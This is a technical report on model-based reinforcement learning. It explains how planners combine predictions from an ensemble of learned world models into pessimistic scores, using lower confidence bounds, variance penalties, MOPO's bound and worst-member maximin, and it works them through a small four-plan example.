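# Turning the predictions of a model ensemble into a pessimistic planning objective

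## Planning with several learned models at once

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and chooses among actions by comparing those predictions. The predictor is called a world model or dynamics model. It is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the current state of the environment and an action and outputs the next state. Often it also outputs the reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. As Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *World Models*, many researchers now use the term "world model" for general-purpose simulators of all kinds, but planning needs only the narrow version defined here.

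A world model lets an agent try out a plan without carrying it out. The agent feeds the current state and the plan's first action into the model to predict the next state, then feeds in that state with the second action, and continues for H steps. This imagined sequence is called a rollout, H is its horizon, and the sum of its rewards is the plan's predicted return. Because learned models have errors, a search for the plan with the highest predicted return tends to find plans whose returns the model overestimates. One defence is to train several models separately (an ensemble, in which each model is a member) and lower a plan's score when the members disagree about it. The agent can subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or variance of their predictions, use the lowest prediction, or average the worst few outcomes.

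### How PETS plans

The usual historical example is PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS trains five networks on the agent's experience so far. Each network gets its own random resample of the data, drawn with replacement and as large as the original, so any one record is missing from about 37% of the resamples. Each network outputs a normal distribution over next states, with a mean and a variance, whereas a simpler model would output a single guess.

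At every time step the agent then runs this loop:

1. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences from a probability distribution.
2. For each candidate, start 20 copies of the current state (the particles). To move a particle one step, give its state and the next action to one of the members, and draw the particle's new state at random from the distribution that this member outputs.
3. Add up the rewards along each particle's path and average the 20 totals. The average is the candidate's score.
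4. Shift the probability distribution towards the best-scoring candidates, draw a new batch, and repeat for a few rounds.
5. Execute only the first action of the winning sequence, observe where it really leads, and start again from there.

The draw-score-refit search in steps 1 to 4 is the cross-entropy method (CEM). Replanning after every action is model predictive control, which limits the damage from a bad plan because the agent takes only one step of each plan. After each trial, the agent adds the new data to its dataset and retrains the networks.

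On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, two methods that learn without a world model. But PETS is not pessimistic, because step 3 takes a plain average. Making it pessimistic requires changing only that step. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) did this in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, where they kept the PETS loop but scored each candidate on only the worse half of its particles. This report calls any formula used in step 3 an aggregation rule.

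### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that all have a true value of zero. Its predictions are unbiased, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 such draws as 5.015. By symmetry, half of that gap lies above zero, so the chosen plan's predicted value is about 2.5 too high on average.

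Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that a decision-maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and chooses the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment. The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. The same calculation gives 0.85 for three plans, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) published correction, the expected disappointment with three options is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart.

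Model errors can affect a real planner's choice less or more than they do in this toy case. Similar plans share much of their error, so a hundred candidates amount to fewer than a hundred independent draws. But CEM concentrates its later candidates around the plans that currently score highest, where true values differ little and errors can determine the ranking.

Averaging over an ensemble helps to the extent that the members' errors are independent. With five independent members, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the score of the top-ranked plan among the hundred is too high by about 1.1 instead of 2.5. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the overestimate is still about 1.9, because averaging cannot remove errors that the members share.

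When the errors belong to a learned model, researchers call the result model exploitation. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". They trained a network on records from a simulated chemical reactor, then searched for valve settings to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. When they applied the plan, the reactor strayed far from the predicted path and its pressure exceeded the 300 kPa safety limit.

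Boney and colleagues also tested trained PETS ensembles on the half-cheetah. Planning with the gradient-based optimiser Adam failed and drove the simulator into unstable states. Adding a penalty on trajectories unlike the training data fixed this and gave an average return of 12,796. With CEM, the same penalty raised the return from 10,955 to 12,967, but this effect was smaller and less certain, given standard deviations of around 3,000. The penalty made no noticeable difference on a simple pole-balancing task, because the model was already accurate in the region the planner searched. They concluded that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors.

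*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) gives the clearest recent measurements of a planner exploiting model error. They used a published world model, DINO-WM, on a navigation task in which the agent must pass through a door in a wall. They ran CEM for 30 rounds and executed its current plan after each one. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the plan's success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and, in a 60-round search, to 0.28. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, and the search was selecting mostly on model error.

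Tian and colleagues traced this failure to the training data. The stored positions recorded only half of the movement visible in the images, so the model underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Other failures start with the planner. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that nothing confines an optimised action sequence to behaviour in the model's training data. The search reaches unfamiliar states, where small errors accumulate with each step.

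Exploitation is common but not inevitable. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, that share was at most 8%, and in two of them it was zero.

### What disagreement measures

Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the robot collects. For example, a robot that has crossed a wet floor a thousand times may know that it slips on one crossing in ten, but the slips are still random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when a robot that has never touched a wet floor does not know whether it will slip once in ten crossings or every time. Pessimism about an ensemble is meant to target epistemic uncertainty. An agent that wants a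 high average return can accept a known one-in-ten chance of slipping, because the prediction already accounts for it, but it has good reason to distrust a prediction about floors it has never seen.

PETS represents aleatoric uncertainty by the variance that each network outputs and epistemic uncertainty by the differences between the networks' means. If one network predicts a position with mean 4 and variance 1, and another predicts mean 6 and variance 1, the total variance is 2, which is the average of their variances (1) plus the variance of their means (1).

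*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the type of model. Slipping that looks random to a model without temperature readings may be quite predictable to one that has them. More data also doesn't always remove epistemic uncertainty, as Young (2026) proves with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from situation 0, where outcomes are coin flips, while the outcome in situation 1 depends on a hidden bit. A million more records from situation 0 reveal nothing about situation 1, but a single record from situation 1 is enough to determine the bit. Similarly, the robot can't learn how it will move on a wet floor by practicing more on dry ones.

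Disagreement between ensemble members can indicate a lack of data because all plausible models agree where data are plentiful and diverge where they are scarce. Ideally, the members would be random draws from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all possible world models, weighted by how well each fits the data and the agent's prior assumptions. The fraction of members that predict a crash would then estimate the probability of a crash. Ensembles of neural networks imitate this pattern of agreement and divergence, and Chua and colleagues describe theirs as a collection of plausible models.

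Ensemble members only roughly resemble samples from the posterior, because training looks for one good fit from each random starting point and does not sample fits in proportion to their probability. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022), ensembles of linear models do follow the posterior, but ensembles of standard neural networks do not. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that even an infinitely large ensemble of such networks fails to converge to the true posterior, though in practice these ensembles often beat methods with a stronger Bayesian justification. Several members may also settle on nearly the same solution, because ordinary training does nothing to keep them apart, according to *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021). If one member in five predicts a crash, that is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not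 mean the chance of a crash is 20%.

### Where the predictions meet, and four plans to compare

The planner has to merge the members' predictions at some point to produce a single score. The earliest it can do this is at the predicted state, by averaging the members' next states after each step and continuing from the average. Chua and colleagues tried this as a baseline and found that it took little compute, but small biases compound and the planner gets no measure of how accurate its state estimate is. The average may also be a state that no member predicts, such as a ball inside a post when half the members predict that it will pass on the left and half on the right.

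A planner can instead keep the rollouts separate and combine the rewards at each step, or the values. A value is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, which many systems add at the end of a short rollout. A planner can exploit errors in values just as it can exploit errors in predicted states. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added planning to an agent that had previously acted without it, and its normalised score on a set of locomotion tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67. Its world model was about as accurate as that of another agent that benefited from planning. They attributed the drop to overestimated values and addressed it by training ten value functions and using the lowest estimate.

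The last option is to merge whole returns, where each member rolls out the entire plan and the planner combines the totals. *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) averages the return estimates from four dynamics networks. If each member follows its own rollout, averaging the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as averaging the totals, but most pessimistic rules don't have this property.

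The following sections apply every rule to the same small example. Five members each predict a total return for each of four plans. For simplicity, the members are deterministic, so any variation within a row is disagreement between them.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
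| C | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 12.8 |
| D | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 22.4 | 12 |

A planner that averages the members' predictions picks plan C, even though member 5 predicts a disaster for it. No member predicts a return of 12.8, which is only the average. The agent gets 16 if the first four members are right and nothing if the fifth is right. Member 5 may be the only one whose resample included a rare recorded crash, or it may have trained badly, and we can't tell which from the predictions alone.

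Plans B and D both average 12. The predictions for B vary gradually from member to member, while D reaches 12 only because member 5 predicts 22.4. Without member 5, D would average 9.4 and rank last.

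## Subtracting the spread: lower confidence bounds and variance penalties

An obvious way to allow for disagreement is to measure how far apart the members' predictions for a plan lie, and to subtract a multiple of that from their average. Two versions are common. The lower confidence bound (LCB) uses the spread, which is the standard deviation of the members' predictions:

LCB score = mean − κ × spread

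The variance penalty uses the square of the spread:

variance-penalty score = mean − λ × spread²

The constants κ and λ set the degree of pessimism. At zero, both formulas give the plain average.

Take plan B, with predictions of 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8. They differ from their mean of 12 by 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The squares of these differences average 8, so the spread is √8, or 2.83. With κ = 1 the LCB is 12 − 2.83 = 9.17, and with λ = 0.1 the variance penalty gives 12 − 0.8 = 11.2. The same steps give the other scores:

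| Plan | Mean | Spread | LCB (κ = 1) | Variance penalty (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.63 | 9.37 | 9.96 |
| B | 12 | 2.83 | 9.17 | 11.20 |
| C | 12.8 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 8.70 |
| D | 12 | 5.20 | 6.80 | 9.30 |

A planner using this LCB picks plan A, one using this variance penalty picks B, and one using plain averaging picks C. The choice between A and B depends more on the constants than on the formulas. As κ rises from zero, plan C has the highest LCB up to 0.22, then B up to 0.91, then A. Raising λ in the variance penalty produces the same order, with the switch from C to B at λ = 0.024 and from B to A at λ = 0.26.

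When the spread doubles, the LCB's penalty doubles and the variance penalty quadruples. With the constants in the table, the two penalties are equal at a spread of 10. The variance penalty is smaller for all four plans because their spreads are below 10, but it would be larger for any plan with a spread above 10.

Published descriptions sometimes confuse the variance with the standard deviation. Singh (2026) examined RWM-U in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. RWM-U trains a walking robot's controller inside a learned simulator and penalises disagreement among five predictors. The formula in the RWM-U paper uses the variance, but the code computes the standard deviation, and that paper's first author confirmed that the code is correct.

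Many systems measure disagreement about states instead of returns. A code listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the variance of the members' predicted next states from the reward at every step of a plan. The constant λ then also converts disagreement about positions and speeds into units of reward.

### What the constants mean

If a plan's possible returns follow a normal distribution, and the members' mean and spread match those of the distribution, the LCB is a quantile. The plan has a 5% chance of returning less than the LCB when κ = 1.645, and about a 16% chance when κ = 1.

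Real ensembles can be far from meeting the second condition. Singh found that over 100-step rollouts, the robot's true state lay within one spread of the RWM-U ensemble's prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. One cause is that the released code feeds every member the ensemble's average state at each step, so the members have little chance to drift apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. The spread still ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error. The test covers one robot and one dataset, but it is a good reason to treat κ as a setting to tune rather than a statement about probabilities. A larger κ can correct a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but not one that falls further behind the error as the rollout gets longer.

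The variance penalty has its own interpretation, from economics. Suppose an agent assigns a return x the utility −e^(−ax), so each extra unit of return is worth less than the one before. A larger a makes the agent more risk-averse. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed return that the agent values as much as the gamble. When returns are normally distributed, the certainty equivalent is exactly the mean minus a/2 times the variance, so λ = 0.1 corresponds to a = 0.2.

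The example shows how much the variance penalty depends on assuming a normal distribution. If we treat the five predictions for each plan as equally likely outcomes and calculate the certainty equivalent directly, A scores 9.96 and B scores 11.23, almost the same as in the table. But C scores 7.29 instead of 8.70, and D scores 10.42 instead of 9.30. The variance penalty is too small for C, where one member predicts a very bad outcome, and too large for D, where one member predicts a very good one.

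The two rules also respond differently to a change of units. If a designer doubles every reward in the task, the mean, the spread and every LCB score double, so the ranking stays the same. The variance quadruples, so the variance penalty doubles relative to the mean, which can change the ranking. In the example, B still ranks first after doubling, but tripling the rewards gives B a score of 28.8 and A a score of 29.64, so the planner switches to A. A value of λ that works on one task may therefore be badly wrong on another with larger rewards, while the same κ can be used for both.

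### How a better prediction can lower the score

Oddly, both rules can lower a plan's score when one member's prediction rises and the others stay the same. If all five members predict 10, the plan scores 10 under both rules. If the fifth member instead predicts 30, the mean rises to 14 and the spread to 8, so the plan's LCB with κ = 1 is 6 and its variance-penalty score with λ = 0.1 is 7.6.

To see when this happens, start with N members that all predict the same return and raise one prediction by an amount g. The mean rises by g/N. The spread rises from zero to g√(N−1)/N. The LCB therefore changes by

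(g/N) × (1 − κ√(N−1)),

which is negative whenever κ is greater than 1/√(N−1). For five members the threshold is 0.5, and the size of g makes no difference. For ten members it is 0.33. Adding members makes the problem worse, because a lone high prediction then adds less to the mean relative to what it adds to the spread.

The variance penalty has no such threshold for λ. A favorable surprise raises the score if its size g is below N/(λ(N−1)) and lowers it if g is above that value, which is 12.5 for five members and λ = 0.1.

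Plan D is this case with g = 13. If member 5 lowered its prediction from 22.4 to 9.4 to match the other four, D's LCB would rise from 6.8 to 9.4, and D would move from third place to first, just ahead of A.

Researchers in finance have studied the same defect, since investors have long traded off average return against variance. They call a score monotonic if improving an outcome can never make the score worse. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, note that scores built from a mean and a deviation are generally not monotonic, and they work out which ones are. When the penalty is a fixed multiple of a deviation measure such as the spread, monotonicity requires that the penalty never exceed the gap between the mean and the worst outcome, so the score can never drop below the worst prediction. D breaks this condition, because it scores 6.8 when no member predicts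 less than 9.4.

One repair is to count only the deviations below the mean. *A composition between risk and deviation measures* (2015) calls the usual mean-and-standard-deviation measure flawed because it penalises profit and loss in the same way, and gives this one-sided "semi-deviation" as an alternative. With a multiplier of 1, the four plans score 9.55, 10, 7.08 and 9.67, so the planner picks B, and D moves ahead of A. The plan with four tens and a 30 scores 10.42, correctly beating the plan with five tens.

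A good reply to this objection is that, because of model exploitation, a lone high prediction is often an error that the planner's search has found. Evers and colleagues tested this with their system EfficientTDMPC. From 512 stored states on each of four tasks, they searched for a good action sequence once with the return estimate of a single pair of networks and once with the average over the whole ensemble. The sequences found with the single pair had very high predicted returns but did much worse in the simulator, often worse than the action the agent would have taken without any search. The averaged estimates were lower and agreed better with the simulator.

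This is a reason to ignore member 5's 22.4 and value plan D at about 9.4, but it doesn't by itself justify 6.8. Going lower requires an argument that the disagreement also casts doubt on the other four predictions. If the plan leads somewhere the training data don't cover, their agreement on 9.4 may be a coincidence or a shared error. Sometimes that is true, and then the LCB's low score is sensible. But the formula can't distinguish that case from one where member 5's high prediction is correct.

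### MOPO and the lower bound on true return

The penalties so far have been plausible but unproven. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, a penalised score never exceeds the true return. It addresses offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recorded experience and can't collect more to correct its model. MOPO trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in any state, but the argument also applies to planning.

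The proof first compares the policy's return in the model with its return in reality. It considers trajectories that follow the model for the first few steps and reality after that. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected return by an amount that depends on how much better or worse a single predicted next state is than the real one, judged by the true rewards still to come. Adding up these changes over all switching points gives the whole difference between the two returns. The sum runs over the states that the policy visits in the model, which the agent can generate without acting in the real world.

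The agent doesn't know the true value of future states, so the second step replaces each of these one-step differences with an upper limit. Yu and colleagues offer two ways to get one:

- If no reward exceeds r_max and future rewards shrink by a discount factor γ per step, no state can be worth more than r_max/(1−γ). The one-step difference is then at most this value times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states. That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any event.
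- If nearby states always have similar values, the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the predicted and real next states. The constant says how steeply value can change from one state to the next.

Third, the proof assumes an error estimator u that is never smaller than the model's actual error for any state and action. Subtracting λu from the reward at each step, with λ taken from the upper limit above, then offsets the largest overestimate of return that the model's error can cause, so the policy's true return is at least its penalised return in the model.

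It follows that, if training finds the best policy in the penalised model, that policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the estimated error that the other policy accumulates in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate the other policy's return by as much as λ times this error, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. If the model is accurate wherever the recorded behaviour went, the trained policy should do about as well as that behaviour or better.

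The bound can be very loose. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the first option gives λ = 99. A model error of 1% at some step then subtracts 0.99 from that step's reward, which is almost the largest reward possible. The second option can be tighter, but Yu and colleagues say its assumption is generally impossible to verify in their setting.

Their implementation departs from the proof at the most important point, the choice of u. MOPO's networks, like those in PETS, each estimate the noise in the next state, and the program uses the largest of these estimates as u. The penalty therefore measures predicted noise rather than disagreement among the networks. Five networks that each predict a different next state with little noise would receive almost no penalty, while a random but familiar situation would receive a large one. Yu and colleagues write that the estimator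 "lacks theoretical guarantees" and treat λ as a number to tune. On their main benchmark they used values between 0.5 and 5.

MOPO still had a higher average score than MBPO, the unpenalised method it builds on, in 11 of 12 combinations of robot and dataset. The exception was a one-legged hopper with a mix of expert and mediocre data, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. Many of the other gaps were small compared with the variation between runs.

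Yu and colleagues also compared different penalties, including one based on how far any member's prediction lies from the ensemble average. They used two tasks with ordinary recorded data and two that required new behaviour: a half-cheetah that had only recordings of running had to jump, and a four-legged "ant" that had learned to walk straight ahead had to walk at an angle of 30 degrees. These are the average returns over six training runs:

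| Task | Largest noise estimate | Disagreement | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed data | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,449 ± 115 | 6,409 ± 429 |
| Walker, mixed data | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,924 ± 752 | 1,421 ± 359 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | 4,017 ± 144 | 3,577 ± 461 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| Ant, 30-degree angle | 2,531 ± 137 | 2,256 ± 288 | 19 ± 49 |

Using a penalty made a very large difference on the two tasks that took the agent away from its data, but it didn't change the average on the first task. The choice between noise and disagreement mattered less, though noise did moderately better on the two harder tasks.

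A further test on the jumping task compared using the largest noise estimate with using the average. The largest gave 4140.6 ± 88 and the average gave 4166.3 ± 228.8, over three runs each. Yu and colleagues had chosen the largest to be more conservative, but this result gives no reason to prefer it.

### Why a lower bound suits a fixed dataset

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) examines whether some other approach could do better than pessimism, a question MOPO's guarantee leaves open. The paper begins with a choice among single actions, where the agent estimates each action's value by averaging its recorded rewards. Uneven data make the optimizer's curse worse here, because the actions with the fewest records have the noisiest averages.

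A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one good action has a true value of 1 and 100 records, while 20 useless actions each have a true value of 0 and one record. The noise in a single record has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will choose a useless one about 97% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each average lowers the good action's score by 0.2 and each useless action's score by 2. The agent then chooses a useless action only about 5% of the time.

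For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step and subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, it covers the estimation error at every state, action and step at once. If it is, the resulting policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The bound therefore depends on how well the data cover good behaviour, and gaps in the data about bad actions do no harm because the penalty keeps the agent away from those actions.

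Jin and colleagues then give an explicit penalty for problems in which the rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in a known set of features. The penalty is a constant times the square root of a variance-like quantity that shrinks as similar records accumulate, so it has the form of an LCB rather than a variance penalty. If the data cover the best policy's path well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories. They also prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

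Adding the same term instead of subtracting it is standard for agents that can still explore, because they learn from the results of uncertain actions. An agent limited to a fixed dataset can't learn this way, so its objective subtracts the term.

Both proofs assume a penalty large enough to cover the error, but neither establishes that the spread of a neural-network ensemble is large enough. The 4.6% that Singh measured shows how far short an ensemble can fall. *WOMBET* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) relies on the same assumption for a planner. It plans with a penalised reward in one task, keeps the trajectories with high return and low uncertainty, and uses them to help the agent learn a second task. Its proof follows MOPO's second option, assuming that nearby states have similar values and that the ensemble's uncertainty is never smaller than the distance between the predicted and real next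 states. But WOMBET uses a variance as its measure of uncertainty, and the variance is smaller than the spread whenever the spread is below 1, so a spread of 0.1 becomes a variance of 0.01. A larger λ can make up for this at one level of error but not at every level. Kim and Sreenath report faster learning than several other methods, but their ablations cover the filter and the mixing of old and new data, so they don't show how much the planning penalty contributes.

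### Lower bounds in practice

Lower bounds can work well even when the theory behind them doesn't strictly apply. In *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022) used an LCB to set the targets from which an offline agent learns its values. They combined rollouts from an ensemble of dynamics models with estimates from an ensemble of value functions, giving less weight to rollout lengths on which the estimates disagreed. They then fitted a normal distribution to the result and used its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation as the target.

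A closely related method that used only the mean failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of 18 benchmark tasks. Jeong and colleagues also tried dropping the normal distribution and taking a low quantile of the sampled returns. The lower confidence bound did better on every task they compared, and its training was more stable, possibly because a low quantile of a small sample depends on one or two values, while a mean and a standard deviation use all of them.

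EfficientTDMPC (May 2026) uses an LCB inside a planner. It pairs each of its four dynamics networks with each of two value networks, giving eight return estimates for each plan. The penalty is a constant β times the standard error of their average, which is the spread divided by √8. The default of β = 10 therefore corresponds to a κ of about 3.5.

That is well into the range where a higher predicted return can lower the score. If all eight estimates agree and the predicted return from one of the four dynamics networks then rises by 1, two of the estimates go up. The mean rises by 0.25 and the penalty by 1.53. The effect of a given β also depends on the size of the ensemble. With twice as many dynamics networks, the penalty for the same spread would be about 30% smaller. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats the eight estimates as independent when they aren't, and say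 that this caused no trouble in practice.

Most of the system's measured improvement comes from changes other than pessimism. The experiments started from an earlier system, BMPC, and measured the area under the learning curve on five test tasks. This area is larger when a system learns faster or reaches better final performance. Averaging over two, four or eight dynamics networks raised it by 10%, 22% and 33%, respectively. Combining four networks, some practical changes and a planning score averaged over several rollout lengths raised it by 56%.

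EfficientTDMPC applies the penalty only when it replans from stored states, which it does regularly to give its policy new plans to imitate. The agent never carries out these plans, so it can't discover their errors by acting on them. Evers and colleagues tried five values of β on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to walk. Performance was best at β = 10. At β = 30 it was worse, but still better than with no penalty.

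Across eight tasks, the penalty helped only on those where an episode can end early, for example because the robot falls over, and the final system uses it only on those tasks. Evers and colleagues also tried applying the penalty while the agent was acting, on four humanoid tasks, and found no improvement. EfficientTDMPC uses the plain average when it chooses a real action.

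## Planning against the worst ensemble member

The worst-member rule scores each plan by the lowest return that any member predicts for it:

worst-member score = min(R₁, R₂, …, R_N),

where Rᵢ is member i's prediction. The planner then picks the plan whose lowest prediction is highest. In the example, plan A scores 9, B scores 8, C scores 0 and D scores 9.4, so the planner picks D. Both penalties in the previous section ranked D third.

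The rule has no constant to tune, and changing the units of reward can't change the ranking. It is also monotonic, because raising one member's prediction can never lower the minimum. Member 5's surprisingly high prediction of 22.4 therefore doesn't lower plan D's score.

The rule acts as an LCB whose κ depends on the pattern of the predictions. This κ is the gap between the mean and the minimum, divided by the spread. It is 1.58 for A, 1.41 for B, 2 for C and 0.5 for D. With five members that don't all agree, κ always lies between 0.5 and 2. It is 2 when four members agree and the fifth is lower, as in C, and 0.5 when the fifth is higher, as in D.

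The drawback is that only the lowest prediction counts. Plan C, with four predictions of 16 and one of 0, scores the same as a plan for which all five members predict 0.

### Wald's criterion and robust Markov decision processes

Ranking options by their worst outcome goes back to a 1939 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald. Decision theorists call this maximin, since the decision-maker maximises a minimum. It resembles a game in which the planner chooses a plan and an opponent then chooses the worst model for that plan. The criterion uses no probabilities, so it applies even when nobody can say how likely each model is.

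In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui applied the idea to Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task, lists the possible states, actions and rewards, and gives the probability of each next state after each action. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some "uncertainty set", and it looks for the policy whose worst-case return over that set is highest.

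*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) states the guarantee that makes worst-case planning attractive. If the set of models contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, then with at least that probability a policy's true return is no lower than its worst return over the set. This follows because the minimum of a collection can't exceed any of its elements.

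An ensemble almost never meets this condition. Five trained networks are only five points in a continuous space of possible models, so the chance that one of them matches reality exactly is practically zero. The guarantee still holds if at least one member's predicted return for the chosen plan is no higher than the true return. But a planner that searches over many plans tends to find plans whose return every member overestimates.

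In the earlier toy case, 100 plans each have a true value of zero and the five members' errors are independent. The chance that all five members overestimate a given plan is only 1 in 32, but the chance that they all overestimate at least one of the 100 plans is 96%, and the planner will then pick such a plan. The winning score is on average about 0.35 too high, compared with 1.1 under plain averaging. If half of the error variance is common to all five members, these overestimates rise to about 1.3 and 1.9. The worst-member rule therefore reduces the optimizer's curse but does not give a true lower bound.

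Building a larger set brings other difficulties. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that the robust methods assume roughly accurate probabilities for every state. An agent could learn these only by visiting every state, including the failures the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

A fixed set can also make the agent more cautious than its designer intended. Suppose the set covers 90% of the probability. The chosen policy may do better under most of the omitted models than under the worst model in the set. Adding those models wouldn't change the minimum, so the policy's return may be at least that minimum with 99% probability, and the agent may be giving up return for the extra protection. Guo and colleagues note that the ideal set would depend on the policy, containing the 90% of models under which that policy does best, but most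 methods fix the set in advance.

Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful. The method he tested planned for the worst outcome that chance could produce, which is harsher than taking the worst of several expected returns.

### Robust imitative planning

The most direct comparison of aggregation rules comes from work on self-driving cars. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built robust imitative planning, a planner in which the formula that combines the ensemble members can be swapped. They tried the minimum, the average and the maximum, and compared these with a planner that uses only one model.

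Each of their models learns from recordings of an expert driver and estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a given path in the current scene, rather than predicting the path's return. The planner searches for a path that has a high likelihood under the models and ends near the goal. A low score from one member therefore indicates that the expert would be unlikely to take that path, which may or may not be dangerous.

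The planner works with the logarithm of the likelihood, so averaging over the ensemble is more pessimistic than averaging the likelihoods themselves, and closer to using the worst member. Suppose four members give a path a relative likelihood of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.0001. The ordinary average is 0.8. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.16, because the fifth member's very low likelihood has a large negative logarithm.

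Filos and colleagues trained the models on one simulated town, using a rule-based autopilot as the expert, and tested them on kinds of road that the training data lacked. These are the percentages of runs that reached the destination without an infraction, with standard errors:

| Rule | Abnormal turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) | Busy town (110 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
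| Worst member | 87 ± 14 | 88 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 | 63 ± 5 |
| Average | 84 ± 14 | 98 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 | 65 ± 23 |
| Best member | 69 ± 9 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 | 51 ± 21 |
| Single model | 74 ± 11 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 | 47 ± 15 |

The worst-member rule and averaging performed too similarly for the experiment to show which is better. Their error ranges overlap on all four kinds of road, and each rule is ahead on two. The four-point gap on roundabouts is two runs out of 50. Over all 270 runs, the percentages work out to 186 successes for the worst member and 188 for the average, compared with about 140 each for the best member and a single model. The experiment is still good evidence for combining several models in a way that gives weight to low scores.

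A second test used recordings of real traffic in Boston and Singapore, and the planner only had to predict the path a vehicle actually took. In Boston, the average distance between the predicted and real paths was 3.29 metres with the worst-member rule, 3.39 with averaging and 3.64 with a single model. In Singapore, it was 3.43 metres with the worst-member rule and 3.48 with averaging. These gaps are larger than the standard errors, though ten centimetres matters little in practice. Filos and colleagues couldn't control how much the test scenes differed from the training scenes, so the result is weak evidence of how the rule performs on unfamiliar roads.

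A maximin planner always picks a path, even when every candidate is bad. On roundabouts, the worst-member rule still failed in more than half of the runs. In some cases the members' disagreement correctly signalled an unfamiliar scene, but the planner had no good path available. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that hands control to a human driver when the variance of the members' scores exceeds a threshold, and then learns from what the driver does.

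The choice of candidate paths matters for the same reason. Searching a fixed library of 64 typical expert paths was 20 times faster than optimising a path from scratch. It performed equally well on familiar roads but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Using the second-worst or third-worst model

Guo and colleagues object that robust planning considers only a single pessimistic model. Several policies may perform equally well under that model but very differently under all the others, and taking the minimum does not distinguish between them. A single badly trained member can also dominate the choice. If one network predicts terrible outcomes for every plan, the planner chooses the plan that network rates as least bad.

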